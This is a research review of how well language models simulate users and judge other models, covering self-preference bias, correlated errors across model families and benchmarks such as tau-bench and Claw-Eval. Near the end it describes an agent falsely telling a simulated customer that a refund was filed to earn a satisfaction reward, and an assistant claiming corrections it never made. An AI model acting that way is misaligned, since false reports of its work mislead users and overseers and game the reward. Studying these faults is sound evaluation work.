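Nine judges from four developers marked free-text answers by 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key. The same models had answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen2.5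 judge marked a small Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the small model was right on 41% of the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model on 51%. The judges read full replies, so familiar wording may account for some of the effect.

Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger model improved less when the two were more similar (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy). This is what one would expect if a similar teacher has less to correct. However, the labels were answers to classification tasks, which differ from a simulated user's messages and ratings. The researchers also note that their results are correlations, and that showing cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

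They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, as Kim and colleagues also found. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training as well as pretraining leads models to make the same mistakes.

### The family effect in newer studies

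Studies from 2026 differ on whether belonging to the same family adds to the similarity of models' errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a clear effect among 17 models that answer questions about images. Their records of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 on average within a family and 0.53 across families. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared 276 pairs of models after removing what question difficulty and each model's ability would predict. The leftover errors were most similar in a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models. The paper says this grouping by family was noticed afterwards, so it needs confirming on other models.

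Other tasks show no such effect. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), pairs from one family had less correlated errors than pairs from different families (0.48 against 0.60, in what the paper calls the bad state). The two groups contained models of different sizes, and after controls for ability and subject, the estimated effect of a shared family was −0.06, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.06. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to those of a Gemma model than to those of a smaller Qwen model. This goes against the paper's expectation that a checker from another family would make different mistakes, though the study included only a few models.

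*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. When models in that study made rough numerical estimates, those of the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than those of different families. But the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the data set, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Sharing a family may not matter, but using the same model twice clearly does, so a developer who prompts a copy of the policy to play the user has more to worry about than one who uses a larger or older model from the same company. None of these studies covered every degree of relatedness in between, such as two models that share pretrained weights but had different post-training.

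### Sameness in open-ended text

Research on open-ended text is a little closer to the problem, because a simulated user writes messages rather than picking options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave a large set of models 100 requests that each had many good answers, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and some of the highest values were between models from different companies, such as 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers suggest shared training data or text generated by other models as possible causes, but could not test either because the developers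 keep the details private.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a fair comparison. Two answers to the same request will have similar embeddings because they're about the same thing. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, Schaeffer and colleagues' main threshold for convergence. Same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' paper exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity.

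Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the original description of two clusters, but they do not dispute that one idea dominates. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Neither their paper nor the original reports how often people would choose the river. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks in 2025 and found that models' answers resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

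A family effect is also possible on questions with no single correct answer, but the evidence is limited. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that answers to such questions varied about half as much within a product line as between lines (a ratio of 0.47), but only five lines had two models to compare.

### From wrong answers to user behaviour

If two models make the same mistakes on exams, that is only weak evidence that they make the same mistakes when simulating users. Exams test factual knowledge, while a simulator has to predict what someone who is confused, or annoyed by a third recap, would type next. Two models could make all the same chemistry errors and still differ in those predictions. They could also have the same factual knowledge and both be wrong about when people lose patience.

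Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured one such reaction, pushback, in several models. The study took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compared the real user's next message with messages that simulators wrote at the same point. A message counted as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's own position.

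| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models erred in opposite directions when simulating users. Haiku pushed back less often than people did, while Sonnet and Opus pushed back more than twice as often as people. The Claude figures come from only 200 conversations, but the gap between Haiku and Sonnet is too wide to be due to chance, so how often a simulated user objects evidently depends on more than which company developed the model.

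All of these simulators, except perhaps Haiku, check facts. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21% of the time when a judge model rated the assistant correct and 49% of the time when it rated the assistant wrong. The figures were 26% and 62% for Sol, and 19% and 24% for real users. Sonnet and Opus also objected more to replies rated wrong. The judge was Sol itself, so the ratings partly reflect what a GPT model counts as wrong, but Luna's pattern held when Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of 150 challenges.

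Because of this habit, exam errors can also affect simulated conversations. A simulator that objects mainly to what it believes is false will probably not object to a policy's false statement if it shares the false belief. This is an inference, because Huang didn't vary the assistant's model family. Real users often wouldn't object either, since they hardly reacted to correctness.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared how 24 simulators behaved on coding and writing tasks. They had a language model describe behaviours such as how each user made requests and gave feedback, then compared how common each type of behaviour was. Most simulators behaved alike, and a few behaved differently. Within families, simulators varied widely in their distance from real users. On coding, Gemini models ranged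 from 0.25 to 0.42 and Qwen3.5 models from 0.39 to 0.61, where 0 would mean identical behaviour. Two sets of real users scored 0.03 when compared with each other.

In a preliminary test on writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that the pretrained version of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model came closer to real users than the post-trained version. The two share a base model, so the base can't explain the difference. The result fits Goel and colleagues' finding that errors converge more strongly among instruction-trained models, and it suggests that some of a simulator's blind spots may come from its training as an assistant.

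## Does a simulated user favour text from its own model family?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text from its own family, above equally good text from elsewhere. Nearly all the evidence comes from models acting as judges, which read two answers and pick the better one, a task rather different from simulating a user.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, both unlabelled, and was asked to pick either the better summary or the one it had written. All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy.

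Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised the models' accuracy above 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them, though the researchers accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels on one of the collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own. Swapping made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

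If a model favours its own text because it recognises it, a simulator should favour a related model's text only when it mistakes that text for its own. GPT-4 was no worse at telling its own summaries from GPT-3.5's than from Llama 2's, so this explanation gives little reason to expect a simulator to favour text from related models.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models prefer text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

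$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the judge gives to each of the $n$ words or word fragments in the answer $y$, given the request $x$ and the answer so far. Perplexity is low when most of these probabilities are high.

Chatbot Arena is a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. Wataoka and colleagues had eight of those models judge the same pairs. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, its judgment matched theirs 94.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% when they preferred the other model's answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight models, three of which were slightly biased against their own answers.

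The researchers could compute perplexity for six of the models, but not for GPT-4, the most biased judge. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers, meaning more predictable ones, more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. Predictability could also explain a preference for text from the same model family, because models trained on much the same data should find the same text predictable. The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to models from other developers with overlapping training data.

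### When a model is right to prefer its own answers

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated this justified preference from the harmful kind by using maths, multiple-choice and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then examined the questions where only one of the two answers was correct.

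Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the judge's own answer is correct on 90 of them. It chooses its own answer on 88 of those 90 and on 8 of the other 10. It is therefore right in 88 of the 96 cases where it chooses its own answer, or 92%. But when its answer is wrong and the other model's is right, it still chooses its own 80% of the time.

The real results followed this pattern. On the maths questions, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own answers was justified 96.6% of the time, but it chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where only the other model was right. All the judges made this mistake less often on maths and multiple-choice questions when they wrote out some reasoning before the verdict.

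A judge that failed a question may simply not know which answer is right, whoever wrote the two answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question from a different model. They measured

$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J(o_J, o_R)$ is the probability that judge $J$ chooses its own answer $o_J$ over the better answer $o_R$, and $o_K$ is the replacement. If $\Delta$ is zero, the judge accepts another model's bad answer as readily as its own.

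| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

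Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The effect reversed for GPT-4's summaries, which were the original evidence for self-preference. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in larger models and appeared most consistently in the Qwen2.5 models, though the first row of the table rests on only 20 questions. Reasoning before the verdict no longer reliably reduced self-preference, and it seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

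The control shows whether authorship matters. The effect it subtracts also harms policy training, because a simulator that can't recognise a wrong answer will reward it whoever wrote it. Changing the simulator's family would help only if the new model could recognise those wrong answers. The subtraction can also hide favouritism towards the simulator's own family, because a replacement answer from a sibling model would benefit from it too.

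Chen and colleagues left preference within families to future work, and a few later studies have measured it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews them. Awuni and others compared four families of open models, never letting a judge score its own output, and found that judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 extra points. Philipp and others used medical questions, with physicians' ratings as the reference, and found a same-family preference of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models. Judges' preference for their own output is less consistent. Yang and others tested 20 judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against their own.

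### Choosing as a buyer would

Users seldom judge one answer against another, but they do choose between products. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the model descriptions. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones in 77% to 95% of valid trials, while people picked them 36% of the time.

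The human participants were research assistants rather than shoppers, and the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias* describes this human baseline as preliminary. It also reports that the participants chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 60% of the time, so the models may have chosen those abstracts partly because they were better. Poor human writing is a less likely explanation for the product results. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that the product descriptions came from real shopping sites, whose sellers often hire professionals to write them.

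None of this yet shows that a model prefers its own prose to another model's. Because the same five models wrote and chose, Żatuchin could separate the two by fitting

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is how often model $j$ chose model $i$'s text over the human text. The term $a_i$ is the general appeal of model $i$'s writing, $b_j$ is model $j$'s general liking for model-written text, and $e_{ij}$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra preference for its own. In a full grid like this one, $\gamma$ is the average of the own-text results minus the average of the rest.

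For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, $\gamma$ was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would have detected a 5-point preference 97% of the time, so a large preference is unlikely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text slightly less often than the formula predicts, but one pair of models is too few to determine whether families matter. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result is relevant to its business. The analysis uses Laurito and colleagues' public data, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

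Żatuchin also re-analysed an experiment by Tan and others in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The extra preference was 20.3 points for a model's own passage and 16.3 for a sibling's, although the sibling figure was not statistically significant. A passage that a model writes to answer a question contains that model's own answer, so this preference may be agreement about facts. If so, it is another consequence of the shared errors found in exams.

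A hiring experiment by Xu and others also found that models strongly preferred résumés they had written to those by people and by other models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The preference over human-written résumés was 68% to 88%, which a revision lowered to 67% to 82%, according to Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones*. Because these figures come from comparisons with human writing, they combine a preference for model-written text in general with a preference for the model's own.

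Laurito and colleagues' product test cast the model as an adviser rather than a shopper. The preprint's prompt includes the sentence "Your client wants you to make a decision". A model told to be an impatient customer might choose differently. If the preference does carry over to simulated users, they would favour assistant-like prose too much whichever company built them, and a simulator from another family would share most of the problem.

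### Tests in which a model plays the user

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, comes closest to testing simulated users directly. In 38 of its tasks, a simulated user starts with a vague request and gives details only when the agent asks. The main version uses Claude Opus 4.6 as both the user and the judge. To check for favouritism, *Claw-Eval* repeats the conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, and again with GPT-5.4 in both. The table shows how many tasks each agent passed in all three attempts.

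| User and judge | Claude as agent | Gemini as agent | GPT as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

The Claude agent comes first in every row, and its lead is no larger when Claude plays the user. GPT-5.4 may have an advantage with its own model. Its score fell 13.1 points when the user and judge changed from Claude to GPT, while the other two agents lost 25 on average. Gemini shows the opposite, losing 7.9 points when paired with its own model while the others lost 5.2 each. Applying Żatuchin's formula to the nine results gives an average own-model advantage of 3.1 points, slightly more than the 2.6 points that one task is worth.

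The agent, user and judge in the own-model results are all the same model, the closest relationship possible, so a strong general bias should have appeared. A modest bias could easily go unnoticed with 38 tasks. The developers also changed the user and the judge together, so either change could explain the GPT result.

Most other benchmarks change only the judge. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer help beyond what the user asked for, GPT-5.4 plays the user, plans the conversation and judges it. GPT-5.5 ranks first under that judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranks first overall when Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi-K2.6 judges instead. The paper takes the broadly similar rankings across judges as evidence against simple favouritism, but a modest family bias would also explain why GPT-5.5 loses first place under both outside judges. The outside judges still read conversations that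 the GPT user had already shaped. *Claw-Eval* replaced both the simulated user and the judge for this reason.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulator, judge and tested model to come from different families. Yet its main experiment uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulator and judge, and the tested models include two Gemini models. As a check, the paper replaces the judge with a DeepSeek model but keeps Gemini as the simulator.

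When judges from different companies disagree, favouritism may not be the reason. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) used four models to score the same 200 pairs of responses and measure the effect of adding a persona. By all four judges' scores, the persona made responses follow procedures better and invent more. For factual correctness, the Qwen and Gemini judges' scores rose slightly with the persona, while the GPT and Claude judges' scores fell. Qwen and Gemini belong to different model families, so a shared family can't explain their agreement.

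### How the preference could enter training

A simulator that rates the policy could give higher marks to text from its own model family. This affects what the policy learns only if the bonus varies among the policy's own replies, because training depends only on differences between scores. The self-preference studies mostly measure how a judge treats its own text compared with someone else's. Such a preference can distort a leaderboard of competing models, but in training every scored reply comes from the same policy. If the preference comes from recognising the family's text, the simulator may recognise all the replies about equally, and the bonus would largely cancel. If it comes from finding the text predictable, the most typical replies would get the largest bonus, which would help to preserve habits such as the recap. Wataoka and colleagues' results make the predictability explanation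 plausible, but they come from judges choosing between different models' answers.

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users rate assistants more generously than people do. Any bonus for text from the simulator's own model family would add to this general leniency.

The simulator can also favour the policy by accepting its work too soon. Suppose an agent tells a simulated customer that a refund is on its way without having filed it, and the customer says thank you and leaves. If the reward depends on the customer's satisfaction, the agent earns it without facing a follow-up question. A shared base model might make the agent's wording especially convincing to the simulator. But *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which simulators slipped back towards the assistant's role and cooperated more than people do. That tendency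 would lead the simulator to accept the work too soon from an agent of any model family.

The simulator also affects how much information the assistant gets. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), the simulated user holds facts and preferences that the assistant must find out, and a separate rater scores the result. The assistant's score can therefore depend on how readily the user shares them, even if the rater is fair. *Claw-Eval* found that different models playing the user release information at different rates, and gives this as one reason why an agent's scores with different simulated users aren't comparable.

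*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses an explicit gate to control what the simulated user reveals to an AI companion. In an audit of the gate, two models from different families labelled 3,000 turns and agreed on only 50.9% of them. The paper attributes the disagreements to consistent differences in where the models draw the line between categories. A policy may therefore need to behave differently to get different simulator models to disclose information, though the audit gives no indication that either model discloses more to policies from its own family.

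The way a simulated user writes can also change how the assistant replies. In *PRISM-X* (2026), assistants were more sycophantic and much more opinionated with simulated users than with people, partly because the simulated users wrote differently. Even a rater that did not favour its own model family would therefore be scoring replies that people would not have received.

A database check removes most of these opportunities. It doesn't use the simulator's opinion of the agent, so a preference for familiar prose doesn't raise the score. If the simulated customer accepts too soon and leaves before the agent files the refund, the database ends up in the wrong state and the agent fails. Scoring from a log of the agent's actions also caught 27 safety and robustness failures in *Claw-Eval* that a model reading only the conversation had missed. Human reviewers, who did not know which method had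 flagged each case, agreed with the log-based result in 25 of them.

The check does not stop the simulator from revealing too much. In another *Claw-Eval* task, a request mentions a "Manager Zhang", and the contact list contains three people with that name. Nine of the 14 models tested scored zero in all three attempts because they wrote to one of the three without asking which one the user meant. If the simulated user had named the department at the start, the request would not have been ambiguous, and the check would have found no mistake.

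## Do simulated users differ from people in the same way whichever model plays them?

Switching to a simulator from another model family could expose faults in a policy that the first simulator missed during training, but it would do little good if every assistant model makes the same mistakes when it plays a customer. To find out how much the models' mistakes differ, researchers keep one agent fixed, change the model that plays the customer, and compare the results with those of real people.

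### 451 people in the simulator's place

Each τ-bench task gives the customer a written instruction, such as to change the desk lamp in an order to the cheapest one available. The agent gets a database, company rules, and tools for looking up and changing records. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in place of a language model, across 165 tasks with three conversations per task. They then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was always the agent in the main comparison. After each conversation, the participant filled in a survey about the agent, and models rated the same conversations.

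To compare the models, the researchers built the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how the customer gives out information, how they ask for or express uncertainty about things, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each averages several simple measurements, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If the simulator's figure is $M$ and the human figure is $H$, the measurement scores

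$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives it a score of 47.6. A simulator that was polite in just under 5% of its messages would score about the same, because the index measures how far a simulator is from people but not in which direction.

ECE stands for expected calibration error. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, took the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers in each group, and averaged the gaps:

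$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of tasks. The last component, Eval, falls as the model's survey answers move away from people's.

When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another, the index came to 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

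In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked for them.

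GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people (in 14.6% of messages, against 7.3%), even when its instructions were clear. When something went wrong, it changed its request more often (19.1% against 8.4%) and used less accusatory language. In an airline task, an agent opened the wrong reservation, and the human participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. Playing the user in the same task, GPT-4o gave a reservation number that turned out to be for a different trip, then apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

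The simulated users' survey ratings were similarly lenient. GPT-5.1, the model that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale with three options, which is 55% of the range. Its overall score was 18% of the range higher. It was lenient about how the conversation felt, but slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

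The participants were role-playing too, and the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey properly. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the human conversations in the final sample are probably somewhat tidier than the full set collected.

### Where the simulators resemble one another

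Four of the 31 simulators were trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The other 27 are general-purpose assistants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and others, and their range on each component gives a first idea of which errors they share.

| Component | Lowest and highest of 27 assistant models | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 22.1 to 60.8 | 87.4 |
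| Giving information | 55.7 to 88.9 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 46.6 to 83.1 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 43.3 to 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates, 100(1 − ECE) | 66.1 to 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 68.8 to 78.3 | 97.4 |

The models' shared error is clearest in the survey ratings. All 27 models score roughly 20 to 30 points below people, with less than 10 points between the best and the worst. The score doesn't show the direction of the error, but Zhou and colleagues report that other models generally followed GPT-5.1's pattern, so a developer who uses the simulator's satisfaction as the reward would get inflated ratings from almost any of them. All the models also score poorly on communication style, though their scores vary more.

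Reactions to errors, however, vary with the model playing the user. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came within 6 points of people, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about half as much as people did. Part of the variation is between companies. The six GPT simulators scored between 59.9 and 88.1, and the six Claude simulators between 43.3 and 59.3. These ranges don't overlap, but the gap between the closest two models is well within the margin of error. The six Gemini models ranged from 43.6 to 76.9. This component would matter most for shared blind spots if it measured reactions to errors, but it counts emotional words, accusations and changes of plan anywhere in the conversation, without checking that the agent had just made a mistake.

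On the whole index, the GPT models averaged 70.5, the Gemini models 66.3 and the Claude models 62.1. The differences between these averages account for a little under half of the variance among the 18 models, and the rest is between models from the same company. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. A developer who knows only which company made a simulator therefore knows rather little about how closely it resembles people.

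How well each company's model simulates a user also depends on the conversation. Phan and colleagues tested three newer models on three benchmarks. The first is τ-bench, scored with the index but without the survey. The second, RealUserSim, uses WildChat conversations and counts how often the simulator matches the real user on traits such as style and pacing. The third compares behaviour in open-ended conversations from the PRISM collection.

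| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 76.7 | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| RealUserSim | 76.5 | 67.2 | 80.6 |
| PRISM | 69.0 | 79.7 | 75.3 |

Each of the three models ranks first for realism once and last once. The most realistic simulator for customer service is the least realistic for open-ended chat.

Models from rival companies can still differ from people in the same way, and not always by being more polite. In one PRISM conversation, an assistant told someone learning English that it had corrected two missing commas, although its corrected sentences contained no new commas. The learner thanked it and asked if there was anything it would like to share. When GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude were asked to write that reply, all three correctly pointed out the mistake, which the learner had not done. Huang's measurements of pushback showed the same tendency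 to check facts in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A simulator with this tendency might well object to a factual error that people let pass, yet tolerate a tiresome habit that they would complain about.

### Does a customer from the agent's own family go easier on it?

If a shared base model makes the simulator more forgiving, an agent should do best with a customer played by a model from its own family. Three sets of results, all with an OpenAI agent, allow a rough check of this.

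*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent with four simulated customers on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, running each combination three times. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulated customers on 375 telecoms, airline, retail and banking tasks, with one run per task. The third set of results comes from Phan and colleagues, whose GPT-5.5 agent scored 82.4% to 84.4% with three frontier models playing the user.

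Phan and colleagues don't state in their text which of these figures belongs to the GPT-5.5 customer, but we can work it out from the simulators' calibration errors. When a simulator makes some tasks too easy and others too hard, the gaps partly cancel in the overall success rate. They don't cancel in the calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps, so the overall gap can't be larger than the calibration error. For the GPT-5.5 customer, that error was 0.188, or 18.8 points. The agent's success rate with people was 63.6%, so its rate with GPT-5.5 was at most 82.4%. That is the lowest of the three figures, so it must be the one for GPT-5.5. By the same reasoning, 84.4% belongs to Claude Opus 5, the only one of the three with a large enough calibration error (0.208), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash is between 82.4% and 82.8%.

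| Agent | Customers from the agent's own company | Customers from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Seshadri and colleagues) | GPT-4o 67.8% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 67.0%; Kimi-K2-Thinking 71.3%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (Phan and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 82.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4–82.8%; Claude Opus 5 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (Jain and Sandhu) | GPT-5.4-mini 64.4%; GPT-4.1-mini 72.0% | Gemma-26B 72.0%; Gemma-31B 73.7%; Qwen3.6-35B 77.9%; Claude Sonnet 4.6 78.4%; Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.6% |

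In none of the three did the agent do best when a model from its own company played the customer. Where the same model played both roles, the pairing ranked third of four in one case and last or joint last of three in the other. In Jain and Sandhu's results, OpenAI's models produced the lowest success rate and tied for the second lowest. This fits the *Claw-Eval* results, where the Claude agent's lead was no larger when Claude played the user.

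The models compared differ in more than family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o and may have seen τ-bench in training, as Seshadri and colleagues point out. The OpenAI models that play customers in Jain and Sandhu's test are small, and GPT-5.4-mini was also the worst at following its instructions. These differences could hide a family effect of a few points. Each study used only one agent, so none can show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an easy customer for every agent or only for GPT-4o.

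Seshadri and colleagues also found that results varied less between runs when GPT-4o played both agent and customer. The standard deviation was 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for the other customers. They suggest that closer alignment between agent and customer may make results more stable. But with three runs per pair, the standard deviations are themselves very uncertain, and differences of this size could easily be chance.

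Zhou and colleagues also repeated their test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators as customers. The two Gemini customers' reactions to errors differed from people's about as much as they had with the OpenAI agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 76.9 to 75.6, and Gemini 3 Flash from 43.9 to 44.0. If models were much less likely to object to errors by models from their own family, the changes would probably be larger. But the two agents make different mistakes, and no people talked to the Gemini agent, so this is only weak evidence against a family effect.

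### How much easier than people?

Zhou and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The gap Phan and colleagues found with newer models, about 19 to 21 points, appears larger.

They describe their agent as a fixed GPT-5.5. But their success rate with people is the same 63.6%, and their human reference scores on the four behaviours match Zhou and colleagues' to the first decimal place. They also say they lacked the survey answers needed for the full index. They seem to have compared their simulated conversations with the earlier human ones, in which the agent was GPT-5.2. If so, the two sets of conversations differ in agent as well as customer, and some of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. This doesn't affect the comparison among the three simulators,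 since GPT-5.5 was the agent with all three.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high success rates to simulated customers who volunteer everything, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never get truly frustrated, which removes most of what makes customer service difficult. Jain and Sandhu's results cast some doubt on whether volunteering information makes tasks easier. Their test scores how well each simulator follows its instructions, one of which is to wait until the agent asks for a piece of information before giving it. Simulators broke this rule more than any other, in 480 conversations. When they did, the agent's pass rate was on average 4.3 points lower than in the same simulator's other conversations, though the median effect was a small rise. Simulators may disclose information early more often in certain kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't prove that disclosure has no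 effect, but it gives no sign that early disclosure makes tasks much easier to pass.

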